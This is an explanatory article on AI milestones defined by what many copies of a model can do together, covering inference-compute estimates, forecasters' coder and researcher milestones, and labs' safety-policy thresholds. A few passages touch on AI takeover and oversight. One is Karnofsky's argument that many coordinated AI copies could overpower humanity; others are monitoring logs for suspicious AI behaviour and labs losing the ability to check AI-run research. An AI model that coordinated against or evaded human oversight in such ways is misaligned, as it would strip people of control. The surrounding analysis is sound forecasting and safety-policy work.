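# AI milestones measured by what many copies can do together

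## Why count copies instead of testing one model

An AI milestone is a threshold that forecasters, companies or governments use to mark progress in artificial intelligence. Most milestones describe what one system can do, such as passing a professional exam or finishing a programming job that takes a skilled person a day. A collective milestone describes what many copies of a system can produce together. The best-known example is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and another is a laboratory where AI does most of the research. Collective milestones exist because people can copy a trained AI system but not a trained person.

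Developers first train a language model, a costly phase in which a large cluster of chips adjusts billions or trillions of numbers (the model's weights) until the model predicts text and solves problems well. Inference means running the finished model, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. Because the weights are a file, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats them the way economists treat research findings: a developer pays for training once, and any number of deployments can then use the result at no further training cost. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, adds that a company can pick its best-performing system and copy only that one. Human hires, by contrast, vary in skill and diligence.

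Each running session of a model is an instance, or copy. One training run is enough to put many copies to work at the same time, and their number depends on how much inference compute the owner has.

### How many copies the chips can run

Language models work in tokens, pieces of text that average a little less than a word. The number of copies a chip can run is the total number of tokens it produces per second divided by the number each copy uses per second.

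Realistic figures come from *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. The group modelled Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion weights, running on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, and then corrected its estimate against real benchmark runs. The corrected estimate was about 400,000 output tokens per second for one rack, or roughly 5,500 per chip. Epoch AI assumed that one copy runs at 35 tokens per second, about the slowest speed that users find acceptable. The table applies these figures to 100,000 chips, about a twentieth of the GB200s in existence at the end of 2025, and adds two variations.

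| | Short jobs, ordinary speed | Long jobs, ordinary speed | Short jobs, high speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 5,500 | about 140 | 200 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 35 | 35 | 260 |
| Copies at once | about 16 million | about 400,000 | about 77,000 |

The figure of 16 million copies assumes requests with about 8,000 tokens of input. A copy that works on one problem for hours accumulates a much longer record, which the chips have to process and keep in memory. With 128,000 tokens of input, Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of these chips and their successors would deliver 500 million tokens per second instead of 20 billion. That reduces the number of copies by the same factor of 40, to about 400,000. Research is mostly long jobs, so the smaller number is more relevant. It may still be too high, because the best closed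 models are probably bigger than Kimi K2.6.

The high-speed column comes from measurements in *InferenceX Articles* by SemiAnalysis, a firm that benchmarks AI hardware. In one configuration, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. At roughly ten times the speed, each chip therefore ran about 1/300 as many copies. At the slow end, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that newer chips each produced about 10,000 tokens per second on a larger open model, but only 13 to 18 tokens per second for each user.

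To produce a token, a chip has to load the model's weights from memory, and one loading can serve a whole batch of copies. A small batch finishes sooner, but each token costs more because fewer copies share the loading. SemiAnalysis compares a large batch to a bus and a small one to a race car. An operator can also spread one model over more chips, which increases speed until the delay in passing messages between chips becomes the limit. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, this delay is a critical bottleneck, and without it providers could keep increasing speed for little extra money. Customers can already pay for speed on a small scale with Anthropic's *Fast mode*, which offers the same Claude models at up to 2.5 times the speed for a higher price per token.

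A lab that wants to automate research faces the same choice between many slower copies and fewer, faster ones. A group of forecasters published the AI 2027 scenario in 2025, and its background document, *Compute Forecast*, compares the options for 1,000 inference chips of a kind the forecasters expected in 2027, each with the computing power of about a hundred Nvidia H100s. The lab could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Running 1,000 copies makes each one thirty times faster but cuts total output to about a fifteenth. The forecasters guessed that a leading lab would choose something in between, with around 300,000 copies thinking at 20 times human speed.

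These counts change over time. Epoch AI expects the world's inference capacity for a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, but longer reasoning reduces the number of tasks that capacity can handle. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if developers get a more capable model by having each copy do a hundred times more computation per task, the same chips can run it on only 1% as many tasks on the day it is ready. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the resources used to train a model to run "millions of instances" of it. 100,000 of the chips in the table could easily run that many on short jobs, but not on long ones.

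Converting copies into workers requires knowing how many tokens a model needs to do a person's work, and nobody has a good estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from late 2025, put the output of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so that output would equal 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may represent less work than a human one. In software tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on jobs that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only tasks the model can already do.

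### One copy, one agent, one group

In discussions of this subject, "the AI" can mean three things. The smallest is a single instance answering a prompt. An instance becomes an agent when it has a goal, tools (a command line, a web browser, file storage) and a scaffold, which is software that feeds results back to it and keeps it running over many steps. The largest is a group of agents that divide a job, pass work to each other and combine the results.

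Most published tests measure a single instance or a single agent. Exam-style benchmarks score an instance. METR's time horizon scores an agent by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Groups have no equally standard test. *Four views of AI automation*, an essay that treats the model, the researcher, the lab and the economy as separate units of measurement, listed benchmarks for models and productivity studies for researchers, but "no public studies" for the lab. The essay also warned that, as of 2025, a model's skill at AI research implied little about how good later models would be, because so much else in the lab affects their quality.

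A good benchmark score for one copy of a model doesn't guarantee that many copies will achieve anything together. Suppose a company has a thousand copies of a model that writes code like a competent professional but lacks what researchers call research taste, the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Any copy would pass a programming benchmark. But if the company asked all thousand for a research advance, they might produce nothing, or a thousand versions of the same useless program for someone to review.

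One copy's score doesn't limit what many copies can do together. With a good scientist in charge, a thousand copies that can code can build in parallel what one copy could never finish in time. They can also make many attempts at one problem. Suppose a single copy fixes a difficult bug once in a hundred tries, so a benchmark that gave it one try would record a failure 99% of the time. If a thousand copies each try independently, and an automatic test identifies any working fix, the probability of success is above 99.99%.

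That calculation assumes the copies' attempts are independent. If every copy makes the same mistake, a thousand tries are no better than one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, regards this as a severe limitation of present models because copies share their biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies can coordinate more easily than people, because they can start from identical weights and an identical briefing, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education first. Whether easier coordination outweighs shared biases is an empirical question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls the number of copies an inadequate measure of effective capability and adds that copies with the same weights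 may share the same security weaknesses.

Even with an excellent scientist directing them, the coders can speed up research only so much. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, considered almost this case: an AI that matches the best human at the coding side of AI research, runs fast, and costs little enough for a lab to run many copies, while people still choose the experiments. They supposed that coding would go about a hundred times faster, but estimated that research as a whole would go only five times faster, because somebody still has to wait for experiments to run, work out what the results mean and decide what to try next.

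Those experiments use experiment compute, the computing power a lab uses to test research ideas rather than to run its agents. Both uses draw on the same supply of chips. AI 2027 describes an imagined lab that uses 6% of its compute for research agents through 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 14% to 35%. Running more agents would have left the lab with surplus labour and too few chips to test its ideas.

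### Earlier statements of the idea

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of group a collective superintelligence. The wiki entry *Collective superintelligence*, following the book, defines it as many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields. Bostrom distinguished it from speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, and quality superintelligence, which does things that human minds in practice cannot. Adding members or organising them better can improve a collective, which does best on work that splits into parts.

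*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares the value of extra minds with that of extra speed. A person who ran ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one. In the discussion below the notes, one reader doubted that numbers help much, because there may be a thousand times more trained composers today than in Mozart's time, yet there are not a thousand composers as good as he was. The reader blamed organisation, since a field can absorb only so much new work. Others replied that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. Nobody in the thread had data that could distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters for AI because better organisation would fix the first problem but not the second.

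In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. To estimate how many there could be, he assumed that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running it takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

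The division accounts for arithmetic but not for memory or the length of the job, which changed the count fortyfold in the table above. A bigger problem with using the number as a milestone is that Cold Takes assumed both human-level skill and coordination. Given those assumptions, the rest of its argument depends only on the number of copies. The thousand coders with no project are an example of what happens when one of the assumptions fails.

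### Speed, headcount and progress

The terms people now use for AI's effect on research keep Bostrom's contrast between speed and numbers. Serial speedup means that each worker does the same work in less time, while parallel labour means more workers at the same speed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and frames each term as a question for a manager. If your staff lost all AI help, how many times faster would they have to work for you to be just as well off? If you instead made up for the loss with more staff, equally skilled and equally familiar with the company, how many times as many would you need? Redwood Research holds that a given multiple is worth much less as headcount than as speed, so a claim of "four times the productivity" means little unless it specifies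 which of the two is meant.

Researcher uplift, which is how many times more research output a researcher produces with AI than without it, is easy to overstate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a METR note that some colleagues disagree with, estimates the resulting uplift at around 2.5. It is smaller than the increase in code because Kwa assumes coding is only about half of a researcher's job, and because some of the new code is wordy or barely useful. The estimate leaves out any help with the other half of the job, so it could also be too low.

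The progress multiplier is how many times faster a lab's AI research advances with AI help than without it, with other resources held fixed. If a lab would need five weeks without AI to make the progress it now makes in one, the multiplier is five. It is usually lower than researcher uplift, because faster researchers still share the same experiment compute. Redwood Research guesses that a staff working four times as fast would speed up AI research about 2.15 times, but says that other plausible assumptions would change the figure considerably.

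Code per engineer can rise before the pace of research does, which makes it a leading indicator. The rate at which a lab's finished models improve is a lagging indicator because it changes only after the pace of research has changed.

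## Milestones defined by the number, speed and skill of copies

The best-known collective milestones describe a workforce of AI copies by their number, speed and skill, though few definitions specify all three. Some also limit how much of a lab's computing power the copies may use, or include a condition about whether people still direct the work.

### The country of geniuses

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to sum up what he called powerful AI. He listed six properties:

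1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, for example, or write a difficult program from scratch.
2. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so with more skill than the most capable people.
3. It can take on a job of hours, days or weeks and work on its own, asking for clarification when necessary.
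4. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where slow software or the physical world holds it up.
6. The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular work.

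A single copy could have properties 1 to 4, so only the last two make this a collective milestone. Those two are hard to check.

Amodei based the speed range on the AI systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. If a page has 500 words, they wrote around 33 tokens per second. A person might need ten minutes to write the same page, so the model is about 30 times as fast. But it is only about four times as fast as human thought, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 tokens per second. Whether the model meets the speed condition therefore depends on which human activity you compare it with. The definition also requires many copies and high speed at once, and on current chips a lab has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

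In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and asked what a national security adviser should worry about if a literal country appeared around 2027 with 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. He meant this as an analogy, not a new threshold, and its numbers are not quite consistent. The essay describes AI systems as working hundreds of times faster than people, yet the imagined country takes only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. Fifty million people at ten times normal speed do as many hours of thinking as 500 million ordinary people. Two million instances at ten times human speed would also satisfy the definition but do only as many hours as 20 million people, so the amount of labour that counts as a "country" can differ 25-fold.

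Both essays leave the country's output out of the definition. Amodei expects powerful AI to run into limits that extra intelligence can't quickly remove, such as the days or weeks that cells take to grow in a laboratory. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring pilots. He guesses that major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, but that prediction could be wrong even if the workforce existed exactly as he described it.

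The vagueness began to matter when Anthropic attached a date. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, tries to turn the description into something that events could prove wrong. It infers that powerful AI would be capable of three kinds of automation:

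- **AI research and development.** AI does all or virtually all of it without human help, and the field advances at least about as fast as it would with human labour.
- **Other scientific research.** In most relevant fields, AI can take over virtually all the work that people could do remotely at any one company or laboratory, once it has enough background.
- **Office work.** AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, and there are enough copies to do a substantial fraction of that work in the United States at once. Redwood Research suggests more than 25%, with a question mark.

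Redwood Research would count the prediction as false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. It estimated about a 6% chance that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027.

These tests are an improvement because they measure AI against work that someone currently does, instead of against Nobel Prize winners, a comparison nobody knows how to score. Redwood Research's excerpt from the definition leaves out the property about copies cooperating, but a lab's research involves many interdependent jobs, so copies that couldn't cooperate would probably fail the first test anyway. It is still hard to decide who has passed. Employees of an AI company could tell fairly easily whether AI had taken over its research, but if the company kept its best model to itself, outsiders might have to wait to find out.

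### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI's milestones have much less to do with numbers. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff a scale of five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and, at the top, organizations, meaning AI that can do the work of a whole organization. The top level sounds collective, since most organizations do many things at once. The reported scale didn't specify the number of copies, their speed or the size of the organization, so AI that could do the work of either a five-person charity or a car manufacturer would qualify.

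In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was on track for its goals of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028, according to the news report *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*.

OpenAI declared the earlier goal, an automated research intern, met on 6 September 2026. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets a standard for the skill of one agent, but it doesn't include a required success rate or a limit on how much help the agent may receive, both of which affect how impressive the achievement is. In OpenAI's records, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved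 at least one human intervention. It is unclear under this definition whether an agent that completes a three-day task once in five attempts, after two corrections, counts as an intern.

The remaining goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes it as a system that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). The 2025 news report had called it fully automated. The two descriptions may be compatible, because supervision could mean discussing every experiment or reading a summary once a month. OpenAI's definition should specify how closely people would supervise the system, but it doesn't.

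The automated researcher is a collective milestone, despite its singular name. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the 2028 goal as a full research system made up of many agents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "a whole research lab in a data center", which is close to Amodei's phrase but doesn't include a number of agents.

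### A superhuman coder in a lab with 1,000 engineers

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written for the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, defines a superhuman coder by what a company could do with 5% of its compute budget. The company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and on average each agent would do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must be able to handle coding in any researcher's area of expertise, but they don't have to come up with ideas or set priorities.

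"30 times as fast" means that a task takes a thirtieth of the time, however fast the agent writes or thinks. This avoids the problem with Amodei's range. An agent that writes at 100 times human speed but spends most of that text on dead ends could miss a threshold that a slower agent reaches by getting things right the first time.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 research engineers. It needs:

- 30 × 1,000 = 30,000 agents
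- 30,000 × 30 = 900,000 times the coding output of its best engineer

One agent can do in a day a job that would take the best engineer 30 working days. Together, the agents do as much coding in a day as the best engineer would do in 900,000 working days, or about 3,500 years.

Even that number understates what the agents can do, because a given multiple of speed is worth more than the same multiple of headcount. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group's later forecasting model, speeding up coding by some multiple is worth about as much as increasing the number of workers by the square of that multiple. A lab would therefore need 900 times as many engineers to match a 30-fold speedup. If our lab also had 30 times as many workers, it would have the equivalent of 1,000 × 30 × 900 = 27 million engineers at normal speed. This relationship is part of the model and has not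 been measured, but it shows how misleading it can be to multiply headcount by speed and call the result a number of workers.

The 5% budget matters just as much. Thirty times the speed of human thought is about 250 tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis' tests, a copy running at 260 tokens per second used about 1.3 chips, so 30,000 copies would need about 39,000 chips. The lab would have to own about 780,000 chips for that to be only 5% of its compute.

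This estimate is favourable because it assumes that an agent finishes a job in no more tokens than a person's thoughts would fill, and it ignores the extra memory that long jobs need. A model could program very well and still not qualify as a superhuman coder because it was too expensive to run.

Lifland and Jurkovic treated skill and cost as separate requirements. In their more detailed forecast, AI first learns to complete month-long software projects with clear instructions and automatic tests, at human cost and speed. It then has to handle much larger codebases, vague instructions without tests, several interacting projects, and finally the projects that leading labs work on. The jump to 30 times the number of copies and 30 times the speed comes after that. Lifland guessed it would take 6.9 months at the 2024 rate of progress, with an 80% interval from 1 to 48 months, and Jurkovic guessed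 6 months. Under this forecast, a lab could have AI that codes as well as its engineers for some time before it could run enough fast copies to reach the milestone.

The skill itself is hard to measure, even when the multiples are precise. To predict the milestone from METR's time horizon, the forecasters had to guess the length of task an AI would need to be able to complete. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same definition, but Lifland's median was 10 years of human working time on METR's kind of tasks and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland called this one of the biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons, because people "disagree wildly" about how capable such a coder must be.

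### Would the company rather lose its engineers or its AI?

By the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project had adopted a less demanding headline milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI meets it if a present-day AI lab could replace all its human coders with the AI, running on 5% of the lab's compute, and still progress as fast as it would with those coders and no AI.

Under the definition in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company reaches the milestone when it would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used nearly the same wording in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and applied it to the leading AI company.

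To qualify as an Automated Coder, the AI in our lab has to replace 1,000 engineers, rather than outwork 900,000 as a superhuman coder would. It could do this with 1,000 agents that work like ordinary engineers, 100 that are ten times as fast, or a huge number of slow ones, provided that they don't get in each other's way and fit within the compute budget. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project describe the superhuman coder as only "somewhat stronger" than the Automated Coder, even though the gap in labour is about 900-fold. That makes sense if they expect the number and speed of copies to grow quickly once the AI has the skill.

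A company that reaches this threshold may not want to fire anyone. The threshold compares people without AI to AI without people, but the company can use both. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimates that AI would be speeding up coding about 20-fold when the Automated Coder arrives, and the group's full model has a median of 32-fold. By definition, people alone and AI alone are equally productive at the threshold. On Kokotajlo's estimate, the two together would be about 20 times as productive as either alone, so a company that dismissed its engineers would lose nearly all of its speedup. A gap this large is possible if AI does most of the coding very quickly but is poor at a few essential tasks, which people can take over.

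The AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone requires AI to decide what to work on, which neither coding milestone does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In the 2025 version of the model, this AI has to match the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers while using 1% of the company's compute, and qualify as an Automated Coder while using 5%. An earlier version of the milestone required the equivalent of 30 times as many top researchers, each 30 times as fast, but the group dropped that condition.

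### The definitions compared

| Milestone | Number of copies | Speed | Skill | Compute budget | Do people still direct the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Millions | 10 to 100 times human speed | Better than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | The resources that trained the model | People can assign tasks, but copies work alone for up to weeks |
| Powerful AI (Redwood Research's tests) | Enough for perhaps 25% of US remote white-collar work | Fast enough for AI research to match its pace with human labour | Virtually all AI research, and most other remote work | Not stated | Not in AI research |
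| Organizations (OpenAI's top level) | Not stated | Not stated | Can do the work of an organization | Not stated | Not stated |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Well-defined tasks, some of which would take a person a few days | Not stated | Yes |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Many agents, but no number | Not stated | Can advance deep learning and alignment research | Not stated | Yes, as supervisors |
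| Superhuman coder | 30 for each research engineer | 30 times the best engineer | All coding in AI research | 5% of the company's | They can still choose the experiments |
| Automated Coder | Any, if total output matches the human coders | Any, on the same condition | All of a lab's coding | 5% of the company's | They can still choose the experiments |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Any, if the AI matches a team of top researchers | Any, on the same condition | Coding and top-level research taste | 5% for coding, 1% for research taste | No need |

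Because the budget is a percentage of the lab's compute, a model that fell short of the superhuman coder's numbers last year could reach them this year without improving. If a lab doubles its chips, 5% of its compute will run twice as many agents. Hiring has the opposite effect, because each new engineer raises the requirement by 30 agents.

### What a lab could run and what it is running

The superhuman coder definition refers to how many agents a company "could run", and Amodei's refers to how many instances its computers could support. Both describe capacity rather than deployment, so a lab could meet either definition while running no agents.

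Labs may run fewer copies of a model than they could because they need the chips for paying customers or experiments, or because of safety concerns. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its most capable models, Astra, after finding preliminary evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, Astra's chip allocation in one group of training and experimental workloads fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

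Deployment figures can mislead in the other direction. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Three agents could take a day to produce what a person would have done in an hour. The figure also doesn't show how many more agents OpenAI could have started if its researchers had found work for them.

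Being able to do any job is also different from being able to do every job at once. Redwood Research says that AI might be able to automate most remote work without there being enough compute to do all of it together. The AI Futures Project puts numbers on this distinction in its definition of an AI that outperforms top experts. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI must have the skill to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at the same time, but it must have the capacity to do any 10% of them at once using half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

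To estimate capacity, a lab can time one agent and its best engineer on the same sample of coding tasks, measure how many chips the agent uses at that speed, and calculate how many such agents could run on 5% of its compute. This is easy to do, but it doesn't show how well 30,000 agents would work on the same code. They might duplicate each other's work or wait in a queue for somebody to approve their changes. The Automated Coder test would catch these problems because it measures the progress of the whole project. The direct way to run that test is to have all the engineers stop working, and no company is likely to do that just to find out whether it has reached a milestone.

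To estimate how much AI contributes to a lab's research this month, you need to know what is running. Capacity is more useful for estimating how fast that contribution could change, since a lab can reassign chips much faster than it can hire and train 30,000 people.

### Opposite verdicts on one lab

By September 2026, OpenAI had an automated research intern according to its own measurements, but it didn't have powerful AI under Redwood Research's test for AI research. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Someone told only that the company had "automated research" could reasonably have believed either that AI was doing a junior employee's tasks or that it was running the laboratory.

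A lab can have an Automated Coder without having a superhuman coder, even though both milestones are about programming and both use 5% of a company's compute. Suppose the earlier lab with 1,000 engineers has a model that can do every coding task they do, and 5% of the lab's compute can run 2,000 agents, each three times as fast as an average engineer. Together, the agents nominally provide the labour of 6,000 engineers. Even if they waste half their effort on duplicated work, they still outproduce the human staff, so the lab has an Automated Coder. But a superhuman coder would require 30,000 agents at 30 times the speed of the best engineer. The lab has a fifteenth of the agents it would need, and each is less than a tenth as fast as required.

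If the lab cut its engineering staff to 66, the required number of agents would drop to 1,980. The lab would then pass that part of the superhuman coder test with the same model and chips, but it would still fail the speed requirement.

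## Thresholds defined by how fast a whole lab advances

Some thresholds measure how fast a lab's AI improves, such as whether progress has reached twice its old rate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one in their safety policies, and in 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys, defined another. Cutting staff doesn't help a lab reach such a threshold. The number of copies isn't specified, so a lab could reach it with a thousand excellent agents or a million mediocre ones.

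### Effective compute and the "3X acceleration"

To claim that progress has doubled, a lab needs a unit of progress, usually effective compute. This counts both the computing power used to train a model and improvements to the algorithms that let the same computing power achieve more. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures the gap between an earlier model and a later one by how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the earlier algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice the compute, and better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

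Because these gains multiply, doubling the pace squares the yearly growth. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a baseline year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81. A lab moving at double the rate has to fit that 81-fold growth into one year. Higher multiples quickly become enormous:

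| Pace | Growth in effective compute in one year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 9-fold |
| 2 times baseline | 81-fold |
| 3 times baseline | 729-fold |
| 5 times baseline | about 59,000-fold |

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely a "3X acceleration" was before 2029, meaning a two-year period in which effective compute grew by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Growth in physical compute counts in full, so an extraordinary boom in chip-building could meet the threshold without any help from AI.

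The eight experts in the survey gave a median probability of 20%, and the ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) gave 8%. Both groups thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to speed up much. They expected faster gains to come from post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training.

When the forecasters then supposed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. This assumption removed most of the disagreement between the groups, but neither group thought a 3X acceleration was likely. The experts put its probability above 50% only if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted it even then. These numbers are only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some seem to have interpreted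 the definitions differently.

Effective compute is also hard to measure because it depends on finding two models with "the same performance", and no single benchmark works well for both a weak model and a much stronger one. Earlier research often used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but this misses much of what post-training adds. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute instead imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other evidence to judge the models' relative economic value. Economic value is closer to what people care about, but two panels could easily reach different answers.

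### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The company considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

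- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities overall to improve at double the baseline rate.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or generally higher productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The baseline is the higher of the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. Suppose the company would expect ninefold growth in effective compute this year without AI, but once sustained twelvefold yearly growth without it. It would then need 12 × 12 = 144-fold growth in a year to cross the threshold, instead of 81-fold. Using the higher rate prevents a return to normal growth after a slow period from being mistaken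 for a doubling.

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it separated the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work from the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. It estimated at the time that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so doubling the rate of progress meant roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, kept the 2018–2024 baseline and described the threshold as compressing two years of that progress into one.

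That wording could mean either twice the progress or twice the researcher productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. Doubling productivity would be a much easier test, because a lab's progress usually speeds up by less than its researchers' productivity does.

The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose AI tools make a lab's research three times as fast as it would be without them, but the remaining discoveries are so much harder that the lab's models improve no faster than they did in 2023. The lab has a progress multiplier of three but hasn't crossed Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic reasons that the pace may stay constant if other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up. The company wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, but admits this has been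 hard to turn into a usable definition.

A threshold based on speed could miss a lab that hands most of its research to AI, and loses much of its ability to check that research, without doubling its rate of progress. The test for replacing all researchers would eventually detect an extreme case, but a lab that kept a few people for essential tasks might meet neither threshold.

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop development. The company plans to:

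- complete ambitious security research projects
- keep central logs of all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- test its models' alignment systematically
- make its own search for ways around its safeguards more effective than its public bug-bounty programmes
- publish its findings, subject to external review

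Anthropic also has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, such as that a developer should be able to prevent even its chief executive from misusing its models. Anthropic won't commit to following these recommendations if other developers don't, because it thinks that if a careful company paused, less careful ones could set the pace of development. It does promise to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, or when every competitor that will soon have one can make strong safety arguments that Anthropic can't yet match.

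### OpenAI's fivefold speedup

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research, shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is that AI causes a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

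OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, put self-improvement under a broader category, model autonomy. In that category, the ability to do AI research without any human help was one of several ways a model could reach the Critical risk level. The 2025 revision also removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

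OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires them during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. In 2025 it had not worked out which safeguards would be sufficient at Critical, and it promised that if a model reached that level, it would halt further development until it had. This response is much more drastic than Anthropic's, but it applies at a much higher speedup. A high threshold helps a company that has promised to halt development avoid doing so over a false alarm, though it may also miss real dangers.

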